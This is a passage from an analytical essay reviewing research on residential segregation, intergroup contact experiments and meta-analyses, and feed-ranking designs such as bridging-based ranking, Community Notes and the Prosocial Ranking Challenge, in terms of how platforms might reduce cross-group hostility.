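In every partition plan for Jerusalem, the remaining violence was concentrated along the new line. Northern Ireland has similar lines, some marked by "peace walls" that the British government built between Catholic and Protestant areas. Balcells, Daniels and Escriba-Folch, in *Does Segregation Work to Prevent Ethnic Violence?*, used police records from 2005 to 2012, after the war had ended, to see where sectarian incidents still happened. Some wards had as many as 78 a year. Violence was most intense where the two communities were of similar size and in contact, including along the borders between overwhelmingly Catholic and overwhelmingly Protestant wards, even where a wall separated them. The researchers think this is because each side wants to hold or extend its territory, and because segregation makes people trust the other side less and fear it more.

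This contradicts the estimate of 600 lives saved less than it seems to, because Mueller and colleagues counted killings during a war, while the later records include threats, verbal abuse and damage to property. Separation may well have prevented murders and left behind a border where teenagers throw bottles. Trouble beside a wall is also weak evidence that the wall failed, because the government built walls where it expected trouble. Mueller and colleagues found 36 walls on ward boundaries, and the cross-boundary attacks predicted by their model were a good guide to where those walls stood. They found that violence fell more at boundaries with walls, but not by a statistically significant amount, and they suspect that well-equipped paramilitaries could go around the walls.

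Evidence from Kenya is harder to reconcile with the case for separation. Bhavnani and colleagues summarize an early version of Kasara's *Does Local Ethnic Segregation Lead to Violence?* (2017) as finding that, in surveys of Rift Valley towns, segregated neighbourhoods went together with low trust, stronger ethnic than national identity, and violence. Observers likewise attributed the 2001 riots in Bradford, Oldham and Burnley in England to high segregation.

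Violence causes segregation, which weakens all such comparisons. Belfast's communities drew apart after the violence of the late 1960s and early 1970s. In Karachi, a survey of 6,275 households found that violence was one of the main factors in people's choice of neighbourhood. A researcher who visits after frightened residents have left may conclude that separation caused whatever calm or tension remains. Mueller and colleagues reduced this problem by using a census from near the start of the conflict. Cross-sectional comparisons of Kenyan towns or riot-torn Indian neighbourhoods are more vulnerable to it.

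A mathematical model that May Lim, Richard Metzler and Yaneer Bar-Yam published in 2007 offers one possible explanation for the contradiction between the cities. In the model, people tend to move toward members of their own group, so a mixed population slowly separates into patches, and violence depends on the size of those patches. In a thoroughly mixed area, no group is large enough to treat the square or the market as its own. In a clearly divided area, each group runs its own public places and has little occasion to impose on the other. Violence is most likely between these extremes, where a patch is big enough for its residents to expect their customs to prevail but its borders with neighboring groups are unclear. The team compared the model's predictions with where violence broke out in the Bosnian war and in India, and Live Science's *Computer Model Predicts Outbreaks of Ethnic Violence*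 reports a 90% match.

If that is right, both sides can find cities that support their case, and partial separation may be worse than none. The model is less useful to a mayor, since moving a city from one calm state to the other, whether by integration or partition, would mean passing through the dangerous stage of partial separation.

### One national quarrel

Petter Törnberg, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, has made the argument that comes closest to an online version of this case. *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022) argues that people on large platforms such as Facebook and Twitter meet plenty of opponents, mostly in quarrels, but lose the local mixture of agreements and disagreements that used to keep quarrels small. Törnberg therefore rejects the echo chamber explanation, in which people grow more extreme because they hear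 only their own side. Törnberg told Hendrix (2022), in *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division*, that two people who vote for different parties may still support the same football team, and so be on the same side some of the time.

Walsh (2022), in *Science Corner*, reran and explained Törnberg's simulation. Each simulated person belongs to one of two groups and starts with random traits, which could stand for a view on taxes or a favourite sport. At every turn, someone copies one trait from a neighbour, usually one who is already similar. Belonging to the same group counts as a similarity, but people can also copy from the other group. No one changes a trait to become less like someone else. After thousands of turns, a sorting score compares similarity within the groups with similarity between them. It is 0 if the groups do not differ and 1 if each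 group is uniform and shares no traits with the other.

When people in Walsh's model could copy only their local neighbours, they sorted very little. When Walsh replaced half or all of the neighbours with random people from far away, the groups sorted markedly. Local influences mostly cancel out, because one neighbour may share your church but dislike your politics, while another shares your politics but not your church. Among distant strangers, some will match you on almost everything, and you are likely to copy them on the rest. As more people do the same, their views on taxes, their churches and their football teams line up into two camps, and any new dispute divides people along the same line. Törnberg compared the result to the island in *Lord of the Flies* in the University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022).

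After the 2016 American election, Facebook tried to create more interaction between the parties in response to charges that it polarized people. Törnberg told Hendrix that this could have "precisely the opposite effect".

Some evidence supports the premise that mixed places are calmer. In *Geographic Sorting and Affective Polarization*, which uses a 2016 survey of 2,355 Americans, people were less hostile to the other party if they lived in counties with more of its supporters, after adjustment for their own politics and demographics. A survey of 362 people found less social distance in mixed areas but no significant difference in dislike of the other party's voters. These results also fit the view that contact between groups reduces hostility, and people who strongly dislike the other party may avoid counties with many of its supporters.

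Törnberg's simulation shows only that distant ties *can* sort people. It doesn't model dislike, and Törnberg relies on other research to link sorting to hostility. The result also seems to conflict with Chitra and Musco's model, in which cutting ties between groups drove opinions apart. In both models, people move toward those they interact with, but Chitra and Musco measure how far apart opinions are on a single scale, while Törnberg measures how many different traits line up with group membership. A platform could improve one measure while worsening the other.

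Törnberg's argument does not support separate feeds. In the simulation, the problem comes from interaction with distant people, whichever group they belong to. An east-bank user whose feed held only east-bank strangers would still copy the people most like her, and the feed would no longer include anyone who might pull her the other way. The model instead supports a more local feed, with posts about the school, the bus route and the flooded underpass. That would help in a town where the groups live side by side. In the river city, where each bank is nearly uniform, a local feed would itself separate the groups. When Hendrix asked for a way out, Törnberg did not see an easy one, but mentioned the contact hypothesis and common goals, with the shared military service of Black and white Americans in the Second World War as an example.

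### From streets to feeds

The best evidence for separating groups concerns physical access, so it applies poorly to content curation. In Northern Ireland, k₀ and k₁ measured how easily a gunman could reach a victim. Hiding a post written by someone in the other group does not make anyone physically harder to reach, unless the post reveals where someone lives or which road a march will take.

The argument from fear applies only partly to online curation. A user who sees many videos of young men patrolling the other bank may well become more afraid, and a platform could prevent that by not showing them. But Kaufmann's families were in danger because of where they lived, and hiding the videos would not remove the patrols. Forbes's claim that repeated contact can confirm a stereotype applies best, because it doesn't depend on the groups living near each other. In at least one experiment, people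 who saw opposing views on social media became more polarized.

Models based on physical neighbourhoods also represent online settings poorly, as Törnberg argues in *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (2025). A household has a limited number of neighbours and moves rarely and at great expense, while a feed can replace all of a user's "neighbours" overnight. Separation is therefore easier to create online than in a city, and much easier to undo. It is also less complete, since two people who never see each other's posts may still share a workplace. Its benefits and harms should therefore both be smaller than those found in studies of cities.

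A feed would also struggle to separate groups completely. People share screenshots, and a post from the other group that spreads this way usually arrives with an angry comment attached. If Lim, Metzler and Bar-Yam's result has any parallel online, this partial separation is a concern, because the platform would have removed everyday contact between the groups while mostly the worst posts still got through. Nobody has tested whether feeds work this way.

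Bhavnani and colleagues' condition that the right policy depends on how hostile the groups are carries over most easily to content curation. A rule made for a city after a massacre would be a poor default for two parties whose supporters dislike each other but work together and intermarry. None of the researchers discussed here argues for keeping groups' feeds apart permanently, and that position may have no published defender. Defending it would require showing that permanent separation does no lasting damage to trust, and the number of attacks in a bad year cannot show that.

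### Separation with an end date

Separating groups only while violence is a threat is easier to defend. Mueller and colleagues think that physical separation may be justified while fighting is still intense, but that it may be best to remove the walls once it stops so that people can rebuild trust. A platform could follow the same rule. If groups on both sides of the river called marches for Saturday after a stabbing on the bridge, the platform could stop recommending posts about the marches to strangers on the other side that weekend, without restricting what friends and colleagues send each other. The measure would have worked if fewer people turned up looking for a fight, even if nobody's opinion of the other side had improved.

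Even a weekend of separation has drawbacks. Rumours mostly spread within a group. If someone on the east bank writes that west-bank men have burned down the school, the quickest correction might be a west-bank parent's photograph of the school still standing, but the emergency setting would hold it back. The platform would also need to slow unverified claims of attacks within each bank, so that rumours don't spread while corrections are held back.

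Ending the separation is harder than starting it, because hostile replies will stay low for as long as the groups are apart. The platform's count of those replies therefore can't show that the danger has passed, and a system rewarded for keeping the count low will always favour extending the separation. The decision to end it has to depend on evidence from outside the feed, such as police and hospital reports. It would be safer still if the separation lapsed on a fixed date unless a named person renewed it and published the reason.

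## The case for contact between groups

If the platform extended its weekend of separation for months, the two banks would also lose any benefit from dealing with each other. Many social psychologists think that benefit is large. They regard contact as a treatment for prejudice, so in their view a ranking system that learns to keep groups apart takes the treatment away from people who need it.

Thomas Pettigrew, a student of Allport's, described several ways in which contact might work, which Lowe (2025) summarizes in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* People can learn that something they believed about the other group is false. They may start out merely behaving well, then change their feelings to match. Some make friends, and some begin to question what their own group takes for granted. Contact may even benefit people who have no contact themselves, through what psychologists call the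 "extended contact effect", in which someone thinks better of a group after learning that a member of their own group has a close friend in it.

A feed can't separate members of different groups who work together, but it can hide posts that might have started conversations between those who don't, such as a baker's complaint about flour. How much this matters depends on how much contact helps, and estimates of that benefit have fallen considerably in twenty years.

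### From 0.43σ to 0.08σ

In 2006 Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies, with more than 250,000 participants in 38 countries, and found that contact was associated with less prejudice, by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. The effect was about as large for attitudes toward the whole group as for attitudes toward the people met. Contact that did not meet Allport's conditions was also associated with less prejudice, though perhaps less strongly. Pettigrew has since called contact theory one of the best-supported theories in social psychology.

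Only a small fraction of those studies assigned contact at random. In the rest, people who never minded the other group would be more likely to have friends in it, so a survey would link friendship with warmth even if the friendships had changed nothing. Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green therefore gathered only randomized experiments that measured outcomes after a delay. By 2019 they had 27, with an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, nearly as high as the earlier average. But the less precise experiments had larger effects, and the average in the three with preregistered analysis plans was 0.016 standard deviations, which is practically nothing.

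This pattern is a common sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish statistically significant results and of researchers to leave others unpublished. Suppose contact really improves attitudes by 0.08σ, and many teams test it with 50 people in a mixed group and 50 in a separate one. With groups that small, the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance deviation, is √(2/50) = 0.2σ. By convention, a significant result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 0.39σ in this case. Only about one team in seventeen would find a positive effect that large, and those teams would report 0.48σ on average, six times the true effect. If the rest published nothing, a reader of the journals would see a strong and consistent effect. With 2,000 people in each group, an effect of only 0.06σ would be significant, so a team could report the true figure.

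Researchers can also inflate an effect within a single paper, often without meaning to. A team that measures ten outcomes may emphasize the one that showed an effect, or try different control variables until the result is statistically significant, a practice known as p-hacking. Pre-registration reduces both problems. Researchers who pre-register an experiment publicly post its basic design and main outcomes before they run it, so readers can tell if they later switch to a more favorable outcome. The registry also records experiments that never reached a journal.

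Lowe, an economist at the University of British Columbia, used that trace by searching three registries. Of the 2,483 entries he found, 53 described suitable contact experiments. Lowe found results for 41 of these, with 39,623 participants, and counted only effects on the outcomes the researchers had named in advance as primary. In this set, the less precise experiments no longer had larger effects, which suggests that the filter worked.

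In 25 of the experiments, Lowe could isolate the effect of contact, for instance by comparing mixed teams with teams from a single group. The average effect was 0.08 standard deviations. In 22 experiments, including some of those 25, Lowe could compare people who got contact as part of a larger programme, such as job training, with people who got nothing. The average effect there was 0.13 standard deviations.

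Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, found a higher average effect of 0.29σ in a wider collection of 209 outcomes from 61 papers, all with in-person contact, whether registered or not. Clochard too found signs of publication bias and p-hacking, and correcting for them lowered the average to 0.24σ and 0.17σ respectively. Registered experiments alone gave 0.15σ, still nearly twice Lowe's figure for contact by itself.

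Part of the gap between Clochard's and Lowe's estimates comes from what each counted. Clochard used the main outcomes in each paper, whether or not the researchers had registered them as primary, and pooled studies of contact alone with studies of larger programmes. When Lowe recoded 13 experiments that an earlier version of Clochard's review had also covered, the average effect was 0.04σ instead of 0.12σ. Lowe's 0.08σ seems the better guide for feeds, since a ranking system changes whom people see but doesn't add other components such as job training.

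Pre-registration may not account for the whole drop, however. Nearly half of the 27 older experiments studied college students, and 70% took place in the United States. Half of Lowe's took place in poorer countries, and many had older participants. Contact may work better on younger people. Clochard found that effects tended to be larger among students and children, though the difference was not statistically significant.

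### Good conditions, small effects

Lowe tested whether contact has disappointing effects because researchers arrange it badly, as Allport's followers could argue. Among in-person experiments that met all four of Allport's conditions, the average effect of contact was slightly smaller than in the full set. Among those that also lasted at least four hours, it was about 0.05 standard deviations.

Two of these experiments took place in the Norwegian army, where researchers randomly assigned recruits to shared rooms for eight weeks of boot camp. This was a strong test of contact because recruits held the same rank, needed each other every day, and had officers who stressed that need. Those who lived with members of ethnic minorities came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. Men who shared rooms with women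 held more egalitarian views afterwards, but the difference had disappeared six months later. In Hungary, researchers randomized the seating charts of state schools, which gave pupils several hundred hours beside a classmate of another ethnicity. Among more than 2,000 pupils, they found no significant effect on discrimination or friendships.

The conditions may still help, though they don't guarantee a large effect. Experiments that randomly vary one condition tend to find that contact works better when it is met. It's also debatable how often experiments meet the conditions. Clochard had online raters read how participants interacted in each experiment and score every condition from 0 to 100, and no experiment averaged above 90 on any condition. Oddly, experiments with higher scores for common goals had smaller effects. Clochard calls this correlation descriptive and has no firm explanation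 for it.

The weak point in the case for contact seems to be that its effects don't fully generalize from the people met to their group as a whole. Some of Lowe's experiments measured attitudes or behaviour toward both, and within the same experiment, effects on the group-wide outcomes were 0.14σ to 0.20σ smaller. Only about a dozen comparisons support that figure, and Clochard, using a different method, found a narrower gap and a clearly positive effect on attitudes to whole groups. Still, the gap fits a familiar pattern that psychologists call subtyping, in which people like a colleague but treat him as an exception to his group.

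Chakraborty, Ghosh, Lowe and Nellis randomly assigned Hindus in India to work either with the same Muslim for six days or with a different Muslim each day. Those who kept one partner formed more social and economic ties. Only those who worked with several changed their beliefs about Muslims in general, and neither arrangement changed how participants behaved toward Muslims they had not met. A feed is more like the rotating partners, because it shows users many people briefly. That would count in the feed's favour if seeing someone briefly had an effect similar to working beside them for six hours.

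### The online surprise

Seven of Lowe's 41 experiments brought people together online, and their effects were about 0.25σ larger than those of the in-person experiments. No other feature of the experiments, including the hours of contact and the number of Allport's conditions met, predicted the size of the effect as consistently.

Lowe offers three possible reasons. People may be less anxious typing to a stranger than sitting opposite one. Researchers may run online experiments more carefully, with participants who pay closer attention. Or the artificial setting may make it easier for participants to guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, a problem known as experimenter demand. Lowe recommends an experiment that randomly assigns people to have the same contact online or in person, which could help separate these explanations.

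The type of group is another possible reason. Six of the seven online experiments involved supporters of opposing political parties, whose dislike of each other may be easier to change than dislike between castes or religions. The seventh, on religion in India, also had a strong positive effect, but it is only one experiment.

For the river city, the result is encouraging evidence about conversation but much weaker evidence about feeds. In six of the seven experiments, participants exchanged only text messages, typically a Democrat chatting with a Republican. Each participant had a partner and a reason to answer. Nobody was performing for followers, and no ranking system had chosen the partner for a remark that drew many replies.

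### Football after ISIS

Two field experiments show in more detail what contact can and cannot change. The first took place in Iraq. In June 2014 the Islamic State (ISIS) captured Mosul, and its offensive drove about 100,000 Christians into Iraqi Kurdistan overnight, as Mousa recounts in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020). Many Christians believed that their Muslim neighbours had helped the attackers. That suspicion kept people from going home and increased support for self-defence militias.

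Mousa ran a two-month football league in an area that ISIS had attacked, and randomly assigned displaced Christians to play either with Muslims or only with other Christians. J-PAL's *Improving Tolerance through Soccer in Post-ISIS Iraq*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomized trials, explains that Mousa chose a team sport because cooperation benefits everyone on the team. Lowe estimates that players on mixed teams spent about 28 hours with members of the other group.

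Six months after the league ended, Christians from mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims than Christians from all-Christian teams were, according to Lowe's review. Mousa also found them more likely to register for a mixed team the next season and to vote to give a sportsmanship award to a Muslim from another team. The vote shows that their goodwill had spread at least to Muslims they had only played against or watched. An earlier draft of Mousa's paper, *Building Tolerance*, linked the results to changing norms about social contact.

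Mousa found little effect away from the pitch. Christians from mixed teams were not noticeably more likely to eat at a restaurant in Muslim-dominated Mosul or to attend a mixed social event. But these were people who suspected their neighbours of helping ISIS, and half a year later many of them were still training with Muslims. It would be strange to call that a failure, even if they had only learned to enjoy football together.

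### Teammates and opponents

Lowe's own 2021 experiment is more useful for thinking about feeds because it also tested contact between rivals. It involved 1,261 young men in India from different castes, which are hereditary groups of unequal status. Lowe randomly assigned the men to single-caste cricket teams, mixed-caste teams or a control group that did not play. Lowe also drew the opponents at random, so a man might spend the league playing alongside men of other castes or against them.

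Sharing a team had strong effects. When players chose teammates for a future match, men whose teammates had all come from other castes picked about 50% more players from other castes. They also traded and made friends with men of other castes from outside their team, but these effects were weaker and did not extend beyond the village's social network.

Playing against other castes brought no such benefit. Lowe's estimates of its effects are negative, but too imprecise to rule out no effect. Clochard is more confident of the harm, and lists Lowe's finding on opponents among the few cases (8 of 209) in which contact had a significantly negative effect.

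Lowe also varied the pay. Some teams earned money for the team's performance, while in others each man earned it for his own, which gave him a reason to compete with his teammates. Contact within the team did about as much good either way, so a little rivalry seems harmless among people who also want to win the same match.

Arguing under a post about a parade is more like facing an opponent than playing with a teammate, and it happens in front of an audience judging who wins. If a feed offers mostly such arguments, the cricket results give little reason to regret losing them, but much more reason to worry about losing an exchange between two parents trying to get the same bridge repaired.

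### Friction and harm

Contact can improve attitudes between groups even when it causes problems. Arkadev Ghosh randomly assigned Hindu workers in a West Bengal factory to all-Hindu teams or to teams that included Muslims. In teams whose work needed constant coordination, as on an assembly line, mixing lowered output but tended to improve Hindus' attitudes to Muslims. In teams whose members could work separately, mixing neither lowered output nor changed attitudes.

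A factory manager who looked only at output would have separated the teams in which contact was doing some good. A platform that looked only at hostile replies could make the same mistake if the exchanges that change people's minds also irritate them. Nobody has shown this for feeds, but the factory result gives some reason to doubt that every fall in friction is an improvement.

Other encounters do harm. Lowe cites an experiment by Ryan Enos, who placed Spanish speakers at commuter railway stations in the United States, where other passengers saw and heard them but did not talk with them. The passengers' attitudes became more exclusionary. They had exposure without contact, which is also what most people get from a feed.

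Even well-designed contact programmes can backfire. In Lebanon, researchers randomly assigned Lebanese and Syrian teenagers to mixed or separate classes for twelve weeks of psychological and social support. Those from mixed classes expressed less prejudice afterwards, but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The researchers suspect that the teenagers had had enough contact for the time being. At youth camps in West Bengal, boys on teams with more members of the other religion were 0.22 standard deviations less willing to play with a stranger from that religion. In both studies, the larger group, Lebanese or Hindu, accounted for the result. Lowe's estimates imply that roughly a quarter of future contact programmes would have a negative effect, even if they met all of Allport's conditions.

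### People choose their contacts

Outside experiments, people largely choose whom they deal with, and they remember the encounters that went badly. Much of the research on negative contact therefore relies on surveys, some of which suggest that a bad encounter damages attitudes especially strongly. If so, a feed that mixed friendly and hostile encounters could do harm even if most of them were friendly.

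Surveys that follow the same people for years can show whether contact or attitudes changed first, but a stable trait can affect both. Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues, in *A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence for causal intergroup contact* (2026), give the example of right-wing authoritarianism, which tends to go with both little contact and unfavourable attitudes to other groups. An authoritarian person may report few acquaintances from another group in spring and a low opinion of that group in autumn, though neither caused the other.

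The researchers reanalysed 31 datasets, with 33,348 participants, using three statistical models. The traditional one tests whether contact at one survey predicts attitudes at the next, after allowing for the person's earlier attitudes. A stricter version also allows for contact and attitudes in all the earlier surveys. The third compares each person only with their own average, to test whether someone who has had more contact than usual later feels warmer than usual. In the table, 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 would be very strong.

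| Model | Positive or neutral contact | Negative contact |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 0.054 | −0.060 |
| Allows for all earlier surveys | 0.019 (not significant) | −0.041 (not significant) |
| Compares people with their own average | 0.008 (not significant) | −0.028 (not significant) |

Differences between people were far larger. People who generally had more positive or neutral contact also generally had warmer attitudes, with a correlation of about 0.31. For negative contact, the correlation was −0.33. This pattern would be expected if people who already like the other group seek it out and people who dislike it stay away or pick quarrels, but also if contact had improved attitudes years before the first survey.

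Friehs and colleagues urge caution about the missing effects, because only about a quarter of the data came from samples large enough to detect effects as small as those researchers usually find. The estimates for negative contact also shrank less than the others, and one came close to statistical significance, so the result doesn't prove that negative contact is harmless.

Most of the surveys also followed people in settled circumstances, whose contact varied little from year to year. The researchers expect larger effects from a first meeting or a sudden break in someone's habits, such as starting university. A change to a ranking system could be such a break. An east-bank user might see west-bank posts daily in May and hardly any in June, and small yearly changes may be a poor guide to the effect of that drop.

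### What removing contact might cost

Suppose again that a city has a million adults, evenly split on whether they would accept a neighbour from the other bank, and that a new ranking deprives one in ten of them of contact as valuable as that in Lowe's experiments. With an effect of 0.08σ, the share of those 100,000 people who say yes would be four points lower than it could have been. The city would have 4,000 fewer people willing to accept such a neighbour, a difference of 0.4 percentage points, which is too small for a survey of ordinary size to detect.

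The effect also varies widely around this average. Lowe estimates that in a new setting the effect of contact alone would fall between about −0.2 and 0.35 standard deviations 95% of the time. On the same assumptions, losing the contact could leave the city with anywhere from 17,500 fewer people willing to accept such a neighbour to 10,000 more.

Even that range assumes that each of the 100,000 loses contact as substantial as that in a trial. The median experiment in Lowe's review gave people an hour together, while a user scrolls past a post in seconds. Longer contact did not have larger effects in either review, so dividing the effect by the hours and multiplying by the number of posts would not give a valid estimate.

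A feed that shows fewer posts from the other side will also most likely show more from the user's own. An experiment in Nigeria gives some cause for concern about this. Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren assigned Christian and Muslim men to sixteen weeks of vocational training, in either mixed or single-religion classes. About a month later, men from the single-religion classes favoured their own group over the other more strongly than men who had received no training. They had become more generous to everyone, but especially to their own group. However, across the five experiments that allow this comparison, Lowe found no general sign that spending time only with one's own group increases prejudice.

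Trials may also miss effects on a whole community, because most assign contact to individuals. Someone whose opinion of the other group has improved may still behave as his neighbours expect. In Nigeria, researchers instead assigned entire communities of farmers and herders to an eighteen-month programme that included mediation, public forums and joint committees that spent money on projects such as boreholes. Attitudes and physical security improved in those communities, although most residents had taken no direct part. Because the experiment covered only fifteen communities and the programme combined several activities, it can't show how much of the improvement came from contact. A feed also reaches a whole city at once, so if it weakened a norm of getting along, the damage could exceed what individual trials would predict.

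Contact trials differ from feed curation most in which encounters they change. Researchers create contact, usually under decent conditions, and measure what people gain, whereas a ranking system removes existing encounters, starting with those users are most likely to report. If it mostly removes shouting matches, people may lose nothing. If it also removes everyday encounters, such as those with a baker from the other group, they lose contact that could have led to friendships.

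## The case for reducing hostility while keeping exposure

A platform can remove hostile exchanges between groups and still show users ordinary posts by members of the other group. Many researchers who want calmer feeds would do this, because they think the harm comes from hostile posts rather than from seeing the other group.

The imagined platform produced 10,000 cross-group exposures a day, of which 200 turned hostile. Suppose the riskiest 1,000 exposures account for 100 of those incidents, and the platform replaces each with a milder post from the same bank instead of dropping it. If these milder posts turn hostile 0.8% of the time, they cause 8 incidents. The daily total falls from 200 to 108, and users see as much of the other bank as before.

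The plan depends on software being able to recognise hostile posts and on people feeling better about the other group once they see fewer of those posts. Several field experiments provide evidence on the second condition.

### How bridging-based ranking works

The best-known proposal is to reward posts that both groups respond well to, in addition to or instead of penalizing hostile ones. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, call this bridging-based ranking. Its goal is to increase understanding and trust across divides, and they stress that people need not agree.

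A platform would use data it already has, such as likes, comments and shares, to build a "relation model", a map of who tends to agree with whom. Most recommender systems contain something similar, because they represent each user as a point in a space where people with similar habits are close together. The platform would then estimate how well each post bridges the divide between groups and add that estimate, with a chosen weight, to the score that ranks the feed. It would check over time whether relations between the groups are improving.

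Ovadya and Thorburn consider "diverse approval" a particularly promising signal. A post scores well on it if people who usually disagree both approve of the post. Suppose the ranking system is ranking two posts about the parade for a user on the east bank, and it uses a simple version of the signal, the lower of the two groups' approval rates.

| Post | Approval on the east bank | Approval on the west bank | Diverse approval |
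|---|---|---|---|
| An attack on the west bank's parade route | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| A proposal to hold the parade before the market opens | 35% | 30% | 30% |

A system that ranks posts by what similar users liked would put the attack first. Averaging approval across both banks would leave the posts tied at 32.5%. Ranking by diverse approval puts the proposal first.

However, an east-bank user could have written both posts. Diverse approval measures how people receive a post and ignores who wrote it, so a feed could score better on it while showing users fewer posts from the other bank. Ovadya and Thorburn do not treat exposure as a goal in itself. They doubt the value of simply showing people more from the other side, because some research suggests that doing so indiscriminately makes relations worse. A platform that wanted to keep exposure would need a separate rule for it.

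### Community Notes

X uses a form of diverse approval to choose fact-checks. In Community Notes, formerly called Birdwatch, users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. X displays a note publicly only if people with a range of viewpoints have rated it helpful. It tests this with matrix factorization, a standard technique in recommender systems. In simplified form, the model predicts each rating as

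rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The model learns these values from the ratings, so nobody has to label anyone as left or right. Raters who keep disagreeing get viewpoint values of opposite sign. The last term then accounts for partisan approval, and the note's helpfulness value captures the approval that viewpoint doesn't explain.

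Suppose 900 raters have a viewpoint of 1 and 100 have a viewpoint of −1, all are equally generous, and the overall average is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger camp rates the first note 0.9 and the smaller camp rates it 0.1. The model fits these ratings with a note viewpoint of 0.4 and a helpfulness of 0.1, since 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.1. Both camps rate the second note 0.6, so its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.2. The second note therefore ranks higher on helpfulness, even though the first has a higher plain average, 0.82 to 0.60, because the larger camp has more votes.

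The method needs ratings from both camps on the same posts. A platform that had already separated the two banks would have few such ratings, because hardly anyone on the west bank would have seen the east bank's posts. It would have to predict from a post's text how people on the other bank would react.

### Five rankers and an election

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the largest test of such feeds so far, apart from the platforms' own tests. They built a browser extension that intercepted posts from Facebook, X and Reddit and reranked them before they appeared on the user's screen. The extension ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the American presidential election. The final sample was 9,386 people, each randomly assigned to one of five rankers or to a control group with unchanged feeds. The extension also delayed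 the control group's feeds, so that nobody could tell the groups apart by speed.

Expert judges chose three of the rankers through a competition, and the team chose the other two. The table shows each ranker's effect on indices of affective polarization and of users' experiences on the platforms, both in standard deviations. A negative number means less polarization in one column and worse experiences in the other. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

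| Ranker | What it did | Polarization | Experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts and comments up | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved hostile ones down | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
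| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* |

The first two rankers used software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to score each post for qualities such as curiosity, compassion, respect and reasoning. The second also subtracted a score for insults, threats, stereotyping, fearmongering and similar traits. A well-argued case for the parade that ends by calling west bank residents savages might average 0.5 on the constructive qualities and score 0.6 on every hostile one. The first ranker would give it 0.5, the same as an equally thoughtful post without the insult, while the second would give it −0.1. This may be why only the second had a significant effect, though the trial was too small to show that their effects differed.

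Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations on an index that combines the feeling thermometer with a question about how comfortable people are having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and of the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40, but this result was significant only at a looser threshold (*p* < 0.1). Part of the narrowing came from people rating their own party lower. Affective polarization in the United States has been rising by about 0.6 degrees a year, so Stray and colleagues equate the change with reversing about two and a half years of that rise.

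The effect is about a third of the 0.08σ that Lowe found for contact. But a platform can change its ranking for everyone at once and leave the change in place, while a contact programme has to bring people together in small groups. The last survey came three to four months after most treatments began, long enough for some of the novelty to have worn off.

All five estimates are in the same direction, which Stray and colleagues take as a sign that many kinds of ranker might work. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team compared every ranker with the same control group. If that group became slightly more polarized by chance, all five rankers would look more effective.

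The rankers had no significant effect on empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both inserted posts from accounts users had not chosen to follow. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that more news about the other side may be "kind of a downer", even if it reduces polarization.

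It is unclear how much the rankers changed intergroup exposure. The first two only reordered what the platforms had sent, but they moved posts by about 30% of the list's length, or fifteen places in a list of fifty. Many users never scroll that far, so reordering alone could change what they saw. The other three brought in new posts and probably changed exposure more. Challenging Stereotypes alternated between liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning posts, and Add News drew a quarter of its pool from left-leaning outlets and a quarter from right-leaning ones. Stray and colleagues do not report how much of the other party each group saw, and they had not yet analysed the text of the posts when they announced the results. The trial therefore can't show whether people felt warmer toward the other party because they saw less hostility or because they saw more of that party.

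The ranker that moved hostile posts down comes closest of the five to what this position recommends. It reduced polarization without removing any posts or significantly worsening users' experiences.

A platform might get larger effects than the trial, because the extension did not work on phones and participants spent an average of only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites in that browser. Stray and colleagues also expect journalists and politicians to write differently if constructive posts reach more people. This is plausible because publishers changed what they wrote when Facebook began to reward comments, but no one has tried this kind of ranking across a whole platform.

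### A week with fewer hostile posts

A shorter experiment on X isolates hostile content better. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to check political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. About a tenth of what participants normally saw met that threshold.

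The study lasted ten days, with feeds left unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it. In one experiment, the researchers moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, they added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics. At the end, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer, while those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder.

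The second result matters more for the river city. The added posts agreed with the participant's side, so the extra coldness is unlikely to have come from seeing more opponents. An east-bank user might feel the same coldness after a week of posts like her cousin's about thieves across the river. A feed that hid west-bank posts but kept posts like her cousin's would leave this source of hostility in place.

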